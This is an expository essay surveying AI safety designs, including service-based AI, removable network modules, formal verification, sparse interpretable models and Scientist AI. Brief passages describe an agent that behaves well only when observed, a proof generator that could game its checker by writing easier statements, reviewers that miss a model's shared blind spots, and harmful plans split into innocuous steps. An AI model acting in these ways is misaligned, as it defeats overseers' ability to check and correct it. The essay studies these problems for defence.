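In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected superhuman AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, because together the services would cover everything a general agent could do, including developing new services. Most early writing about superhuman AI had instead assumed a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself.

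His main example is a superhuman translation service, which might draw on a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to translate difficult texts. But it takes in one text, returns another and stops. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, they penalise any effort on something else, so it has no incentive to acquire money or computers.

Drexler thought this arrangement would give people more places to intervene. Developers can test each component before using it, and decide what information it receives and what it may remember between tasks. They can ask several independent systems for competing designs and have others look for flaws. Development also stays separate from use. For example, a car manufacturer collects driving data from many cars and releases a tested update, rather than letting each car's software rewrite itself on the road.

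Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent, but he doubted that they would stay competitive afterwards. He argued that weak services are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent, and that even a single service is hard to make safe if it is powerful. Some work also doesn't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an essay-writing service. A network trained on the whole task can learn to divide the work in ways that needn't make sense to people. And if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once.

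Ngo was most worried about the service that coordinates the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world, skill at planning, and long periods to carry out its plans. If it developed a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it.

The essayist Gwern makes the economic case against limited systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers and leaves the action to people, who then slow everything down. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect:

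speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the time that automation affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a person's review takes half the time, p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program only doubles the overall speed. Competitors who remove the reviewer can go much faster. In chess, human-computer teams once beat computers alone, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided the games.

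Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as able as the best tool. This argument covers only ability, not the harm an agent's mistakes could do. Language models also fit it only partly, since they got most of their knowledge from fixed text. But developers then taught them to act, and customers wanted that, as Gwern expected.

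### Teams of agents in 2026

On the surface, today's AI systems resemble the ones Drexler described. A team of agents often handles a large task, with one planning, several writing code or searching for information, and another reviewing the results. Adversarial checks like those he described are also in use. For example, OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer to block risky actions.

The parts are different from what he expected, though. They are mostly copies of one large general model, although small specialised models could take over some routine calls. The planner could do any job it hands out, and the reviewer could have written the code it reviews. They differ in their instructions and permissions, which a company can change without retraining anything. Switching to such a team is therefore easy, but it hardly departs from large-scale pretraining.

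GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, at a cost of about $5 each. ProofCouncil solved two more, at about $926 each. The sample is small, but most of the ability evidently came from the general model rather than from the way the system was organised.

Drexler's claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up worst. Companies now sell general agents that finish tasks of a week or so, and the model that translates a letter can also run commands on the customer's computer. Ngo's point about shared abilities explains why. Once developers had paid for one network that understood language, it was cheaper to use it for everything than to train a translator, a programmer and a planner separately. Drexler did think that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and he wrote that no bright line separates safe services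 from unsafe agents.

### Networks with removable parts

Dividing work among services leaves each network as opaque as before. Other researchers try to divide the network itself, so that they know which part holds certain knowledge and can remove that part.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to let organisations improve a shared model without handing over their data. They first trained a public transformer with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds an expert, a second version of the layers that process each token separately. The owner trains only this expert, on 50 billion tokens of private text, and keeps the public expert and the attention layers fixed. Because every owner trains their expert alongside the same fixed model, the experts learn to work with that model and so, indirectly, with one another.

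A component called the router decides which experts process each token. During training it compares only two, and it prefers expert i to the public expert when

r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and r_i is a list that starts out as an average description of owner i's data. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a high score when the token resembles the owner's data. The bias b_i is negative, so a private expert has to outscore the public one by a margin. In the finished model, the four highest-scoring of the eight experts process each token.

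| Model | Overall average | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code expert alone | 30.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| News expert alone | 32.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| All eight experts together | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The overall average rises by 24%, although Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement in their summary. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. Nobody else had trained on the news owner's data, so removing the expert removed everything the model had learned from it.

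The performance loss from this design is moderate. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary model with jointly trained experts scored 46.3 with the same training compute, and 51.5 with twice the compute and access to all the data. However, a three-expert version of FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much compute per token to run as a comparable model without experts.

Gradient routing separates knowledge within a single training run. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which part of the network each example may change. They replace the output a of a chosen part with

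m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the correction that would otherwise flow back through it. The output therefore equals a for any value of m, but the part learns only when m is 1. Suppose a network has a general part and a virology part. On a sentence about viruses, the developer sets m to 0 for the general part and 1 for the virology part. Both parts help predict the next word, but only the virology part learns from the error. After training, the developer can delete the virology part.

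The method often works even when the developer has labelled only some of the relevant text. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the virology part has learned something useful, it also helps with unlabelled virology sentences, which leaves a smaller error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the virology part initially raised the loss even on ordinary web text, by 1.94. They repaired the model with a little more general training, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was 0.03 higher.

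Cloud and colleagues also used the method to control what a system tries to do, which matters more for alignment. They trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond they wanted it to reach and a ghost they wanted it to avoid. They could see which one it reached in only some rounds, and the agent could tell in advance which squares were under observation. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed and to head for a nearby ghost otherwise. With gradient routing, the observed rounds trained one part of the network to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts, and they then used only the diamond part. With 5% of squares under observation, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much observation. The result is attractive, but the grid is very simple, and few real goals can be separated cleanly enough for the remaining part to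 behave sensibly.

Later work has concentrated on dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Their method took 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took 13 million after unlearning, which means fine-tuning a finished model to make it lose the knowledge.

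In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main layers. One training run with four modules gives 2^4 = 16 possible combinations, so a hospital could have the virology module while the public doesn't. They measured ability by how far through training an ordinary model reaches the same loss. In a test on children's stories, switching off a module left the model as good on the removed topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model trained without the topic reached 65%. Switching off a module therefore leaves about as much ability on the topic as the model can gain from the rest of its training data, which may still be a lot.

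Their method did best when labels were missing. With only half the training text labelled, the figure for removed subjects was 60%, compared with 85% for filtering. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on frontier models or after post-training, which might mix the knowledge again.

These methods require a new pretraining run, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They copied the experts that dangerous text activated unusually often, trained the copies on such text and the originals on general text, and then removed the copies. Accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell by 48.4 percentage points, while general knowledge changed by less than 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy rose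 from 32.4% to 42.8% with their method. With the best rival method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. However, their procedure reattaches the removable experts for this fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards. That suits a developer preparing a release, but it is weaker evidence about what outsiders could restore from the public version.

### Why ordinary experts are not readable modules

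Many large models already use mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few experts. Oversight would be easier if one expert handled medicine and another law.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each expert in one layer, it found the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and grouped them by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single subject and about 17 under random assignment.

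*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) gives two reasons why experts do not each specialise in one subject. First, a layer usually has between 8 and 128 experts but has to deal with thousands of narrow topics, so each expert must handle several. Unrelated topics interfere with each other less than related ones when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together. Second, developers train the router to keep all the experts equally busy, so if a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread it over many experts. The paper also cites earlier work in which routing only weakly matched human subject areas.

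Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic. They searched for 58 concepts in 12 models and found that single neurons often matched one concept, more so inside experts than in ordinary layers. They think experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. But they picked the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a model with many experts has more chances of a good match. A network could contain a neuron that closely matches brackets even if each of its experts does many unrelated jobs. Experts may well be easier to interpret than ordinary layers, but an overseer can't remove a model's knowledge of a subject by deleting an expert unless training put that knowledge in that expert, as FlexOlmo and gradient routing do.

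### Proofs that a program can check

A checker examines only what the network produces, which avoids the problem of reading the network itself. Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

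On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any referee to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

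The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short: every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians need to read that line and the definitions behind it, and the kernel checks the rest.

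Small conventions can still mislead people who write formal statements. Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0, because it is convenient for division always to have a value. Suppose someone asks for a proof that some whole number n satisfies 1/n = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts n = 0. The proof is correct, but the statement is wrong because its author forgot to exclude zero. The risk is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, especially if its training rewarded it for every proof Lean accepted. It could learn to write statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

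OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October shows how much mathematics still lacks this protection. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% came with proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), a blog on formal mathematics, so people must check roughly 400 by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but if the wrong sign were in the theorem's statement, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

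In both cases, large general models produced the mathematics. The checker needs no pretraining and far less compute, and it works equally well with any generator. It therefore makes large general models more useful and gives developers no reason to abandon them. The checker also doesn't change a model's goals. It appeals to people who doubt that alignment will succeed because it can verify a proof even when the model that wrote it is untrustworthy.

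### From theorems to the physical world

Software is the natural next step, but specifications are harder to write for it. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, so the programmer has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. For a program that handles medical records, the list of such requirements is long, and nobody can be sure it is complete.

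*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the method to systems that act in the physical world. Three components would surround the AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

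For example, in an AI system that controls a city's electricity supply, the world model would contain the equations for how currents and voltages respond to each switch. The specification might require that no cable overheats and no hospital loses power. A general model could propose a switching plan, and the verifier would reject any plan without a valid proof that it meets the specification, even if the general model was trying to cause a blackout.

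The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + σ

Here ε is the proven limit on the probability of breaking the specification, δ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and σ is the chance that the specification overlooks a harm that then occurs. If ε is one in a million but δ and σ are each 1%, the total is about 2%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

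Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He doubts that anyone can model people, living cells or societies precisely enough, or measure their current state well enough, to prove anything important about them. The electricity example is favourable because engineers built the network and know its equations. Persuasion or a new pathogen would be much harder to model, and those are closer to the dangers that worry people most. One answer is to monitor the real system and switch to a simple, safe controller when its behaviour departs from the model. That works for a power grid or a factory, which have a safe state to return to.

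The proposal still has an advantage over testing, because engineers can read and dispute the assumptions in an explicit world model, while those in a network's weights are hidden. But a world model with thousands of equations takes much more work to read than one line about the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems would probably have to write most of it, and people would have to judge whether they had done so honestly. Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals, would estimate the probability of harm where nobody can prove a limit.

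The most ambitious attempt is Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, set up around Dalrymple's ideas. The agency planned to develop the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and try the result in areas such as energy. In late 2025 it dropped the second phase of the machine-learning work and put more effort into the tools. That choice is consistent with what happened in mathematics, where general models became good at writing proofs without a specialised programme to train them. The programme has not yet produced a guarantee for a powerful general system acting in the open world.

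### Where the parts meet

When a system is divided into parts, how they work together needs overseeing too, because parts that pass their tests separately can still fail in combination. In FlexOlmo, the experts worked well together only because they had trained against the same public model. Without that step, the average score in the four-expert test fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9, although each expert had learned its own subject. Drexler himself warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he asked for more research on how to prevent it.

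Reviewers lose much of their value when they share the generator's weaknesses. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes of every kind. Mistakes then get through in 2% of tasks. If half the mistakes instead come from a false belief that the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those, mistakes get through in 6% of tasks. This problem is particularly likely in a team made of copies of one model. A reviewer's success also depends on the system under review. OpenAI's reviewer prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's, perhaps because Astra's few remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Lean's kernel does not share the generator's weaknesses, because it applies fixed rules and has learned nothing from the model it checks.

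Boundaries between agents do help overseers. Agents in a team usually exchange messages in ordinary language, which people can record and search, and a company can withhold passwords or internet access from every agent that doesn't need them. These access limits hold whatever the agents intend. The planner is the hardest to restrict, because it needs to know the whole task and direct the others. A harmful plan may also consist of steps that each look harmless to the agent carrying them out. Ngo's worry about the coordinating service therefore applies to today's teams. Splitting up the work makes the individual steps easier to check, but somebody still has to check the whole plan, and most tasks have no kernel that can do this.

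## Language models built to be readable inside

Some researchers train language models so that people can follow what happens inside them, whereas dividing work among agents or adding a checker leaves each network as hard to read as before. One approach removes most of a network's connections, which has produced unusually complete explanations, but only of small and very expensive models. Another makes predictions pass through a list of named concepts. This works in a model with 8 billion parameters, but it explains only the last step of the computation.

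### Why neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. The table shows an invented network with two neurons and three concepts.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
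| Rain | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Music | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.50 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the neurons' activity by that concept's pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the results. When only rain is present, the check gives 1 for rain and −0.5 for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative results. When rain and music occur together, the two neurons' activities are 0.50 and 0.87, and rain and music each score only 0.5. Sharing neurons works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But a person who watches only neuron 1 sees it rise for rain and fall for music and law, and can't tell what the neuron represents.

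In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) estimated how tightly a network packs its concepts. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block be active at a time. Each of the 20 neurons they examined by hand had one recognisable subject, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. When they trained an ordinary, narrower block to imitate a sparse one, each neuron in the ordinary block mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse block.

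They also had a language model describe 100 neurons and use each description to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. Chance would be 50%.

### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each table, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. Keeping half the weights, for example, would turn a row of 0.9, −0.1, 0.02 and −0.7 into 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The share of zeros rose gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. A network with so few connections can't easily spread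 one concept over many neurons.

The team then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. The search algorithm gives an on-off switch to every node, which is either a neuron or a single channel that carries information between layers. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activity. The algorithm adjusts the switches to keep both the number of active nodes and the task loss low. The target loss is 0.15, which is the loss of a model that gives the right token a probability of 86%.

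One of these skills is closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the position where the text should end attends to the opening mark.
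3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies that signal forward, and the sign decides which mark the model predicts.

The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit, and it did badly when they removed only the circuit. Across all the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. A researcher still needed roughly a day to understand one circuit, and the team chose three that looked simple.

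### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Gao and colleagues found that their model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. Suppose it closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. At 40 tokens, the same list averages 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The team could also fool the model by putting a stray open bracket in a comment before the list.

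Other circuits have done worse on new inputs. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuits often misrepresented how the whole model worked. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been following the first name. Yet many circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those cases.

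Drori also invented a nonsense task in which a male name should lead to "is" and a female name to "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. A search that can switch off thousands of nodes can evidently build a new mechanism from those that remain. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones. The results count against the search method and leave open whether sparse training itself makes models readable.

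In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule had to pass reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

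| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, since Drori's two models have the same architecture. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The fresh samples also came from the same kind of text as the originals.

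### The price of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for larger models, training a sparse model as capable as Llama 3 8B would cost $100 million to $1 billion instead of about $1 million.

Part of this alignment tax comes from today's chips. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered zeros make the faster units hard to use. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, because they would need extra wiring to send each weight to its own place. If they are right, Hooker's hardware lottery explains at most part of the gap. Better training methods could still reduce the tax, for instance by preventing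 so many neurons from becoming unresponsive to any input.

When the team enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its ability and its readability improved. More capable models would need more nonzero weights, though, and the team couldn't get past tens of millions while keeping the circuits readable. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the training cost "terrible" and regards having to pretrain a special model as a drawback he accepts to get clean circuits.

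Limiting how many neurons are active is much cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted their loss to

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the width of each processing block, as a multiple of the width of the rest of the network, and K is the number of neurons active at a time. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making M 2.3 times larger brings it back down. The most readable model had eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. Its weight matrices are dense, which suits existing chips better than sparse ones would. But the weights between its neurons are as tangled as in the ordinary model, and nobody knows whether a formula fitted to models trained on children's stories holds for models that write software.

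### Routing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, left most of the transformer unchanged in Steerling-8B and added a concept module just before the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and all the figures for Steerling-8B here come from the company.

Steerling-8B learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Because training teaches it to handle missing information, a user can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a hidden token.

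For each position, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h, which would normally go straight to the output layer. The concept module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The part k is a weighted sum of patterns for named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model discovered during training, and e is whatever remains. The output layer then scores each possible token y with

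score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y

where W_y is that token's own list of numbers. A user can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

There are about 33,000 named concepts, ranging from broad themes to tones such as sarcasm. The company obtained them by having software tag millions of documents and merge the tags. It then trained a classifier to label 11 billion passages. In a small blind test, people rated how well names fitted groups of characteristic words. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

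Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run took 161,000 GPU-hours, or about $320,000 at $2 an hour.

### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions before post-training. They add the sizes of the contributions from named concepts (k) and unnamed concepts (u), then divide by the total for k, u and the remainder. This figure can be misleading because it includes unnamed concepts, which people can't read. If the named concepts contributed 2, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, but people could read only 25% of the total.

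The remainder also matters more than its share suggests. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it had only a small effect on several tests. But models trained with no remainder lost enough ability that the developers kept it.

A deeper limitation is that the reasoning takes place in the ordinary layers below the split. The first equation defines e as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the h that the transformer had already computed. The split affects the model only through training, which randomly drops some of the remainder, sometimes substitutes the correct concept labels and penalises wrong ones. A user might learn that "contract law" raised the score of the word "void", but not how the model concluded that the contract was void. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't make the whole network understandable.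 They also warn that a concept can carry hidden information, so a pattern named "sports" might also encode something about gender.

A critic on LessWrong worried in *Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model* that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The company's steering experiments partly address this concern. The developers add a concept's pattern to the model's internal numbers while it writes, and another language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expresses the concept and how well it reads.

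| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, early version | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, early version | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The concepts clearly influence the text, but steering with them worked no better overall than asking for the concept in words. In the early version, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered toward them. An exact account of the output scores was not enough to give the developers control, so they had to train the model specifically to respond to steering.

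Guide Labs also says controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. Its method suppresses a concept partly by lowering the scores of words associated with it, so a model might still express the idea in other words.

### The size of the concept tax

The concept module takes little compute to run, since it makes up about 4% of the parameters at this size and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. It is harder to tell whether the module makes the model less capable. The table gives average scores on seven tests before post-training and six afterwards, with four tests appearing in both sets.

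| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 10% below the average of the other five models before post-training and 26% below it afterwards. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which could explain much of the gap. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as hiding too many tokens late in training and including little mathematics or code. A fair test would need an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

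The company trained matched smaller models with and without the concept module at several sizes, and concluded that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. However, its fitted curves for next-token models level off at a loss of 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. If these curves were right, the module would make very large models better, which is hard to believe. The company attributes the steeper curve to its smallest models, in which the module took up as much as 89% of the parameters and held back performance. The experiments are encouraging, but they can't establish how much the module would reduce a frontier model's performance.

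The concept share also rose with compute in the small models. Extrapolating the curve to Steerling-8B gave 91.5%, somewhat above the actual 87.6%. So this kind of readability persists at 8 billion parameters, as far as the company's measures can show.

A developer could add a concept module without changing chips. It could also keep the transformer and its usual next-token objective, as the company did in at least one of its small models. The main expense would be labelling the data and repeating pretraining. Lock-in therefore explains little of why large developers haven't adopted concept modules. A more likely reason is that the modules would give customers only a partial explanation.

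### Compared with explaining ordinary models

Researchers can apply interpretability tools to a finished frontier model without paying to train another one. But they usually don't know which mechanisms the model uses, so they can't tell whether a tool has identified them correctly. Models built to be readable can help researchers check these tools, because their developers know which parts are active.

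Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse model to compare sparse decomposition with a transcoder, a tool that learns to imitate how a block turns inputs into outputs. On a scale where 1 means a learned pattern points in exactly the same direction as the real one, sparse decomposition averaged 0.47 and the transcoder 0.71. The test was favourable because the researchers gave both tools the number of patterns and the number active at once. Sparse decomposition may well do worse on an ordinary model, where nobody knows those numbers.

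Transcoders can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model known to reach its answer in several successive steps. A cross-layer transcoder, which spans several of the model's layers, represented these steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. This explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps, which an overseer would most want to see if a model were planning something.

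Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation in terms of its plain neurons takes about as few active parts as describing it with sparse decomposition. If that holds widely, specially built networks have less of an advantage.

Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model beside an ordinary one. Small translators called bridges convert each model's internal numbers into the other's at every layer. The researchers found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the quoted text with a single mark. A second experiment, on choosing between a colon and a new line,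 had a weaker effect.

They suggest building such a sparse partner for a frontier model, but only for a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. That would take far fewer resources than making the whole frontier model readable. So far, they have tried bridges only on simple choices in four-layer networks.

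## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

A model whose workings people can understand may still have goals they don't want. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without preferring any outcome over another. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero has published a detailed safety argument but no tests of a working version.

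Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and do nothing except report probabilities. They blame both main stages of current training for unwanted goals, because pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, including their drive to preserve themselves, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving particular results. Marblestone holds nearly the opposite view of pretraining: he thinks imitation gives models ordinary human values. Human writing contains both those values and the drive for self-preservation, so the disagreement is partly about which of them a very capable model would act on.

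### Weighing several explanations

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each describing causes and effects in words, mathematics or code. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer, taking all the plausible theories into account. Each theory gets a weight in proportion to

2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

The length is the number of bits needed to state the theory, so each extra bit halves the weight. The second factor is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, are called the Bayesian posterior.

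Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year. The figures are invented.

| Explanation | Length | Chance that nobody would have opened the folder | Weight | Chance that deleting it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody forgot to delete it | 10 bits | 0.9 | 60% | 1% |
| It holds records for a tax audit | 11 bits | 0.9 | 30% | 80% |
| It is a backup for emergencies | 12 bits | 0.6 | 10% | 50% |

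The average chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 30%. A system that used only the most likely explanation would estimate 1%. The first two explanations fit the data equally well, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to represent both.

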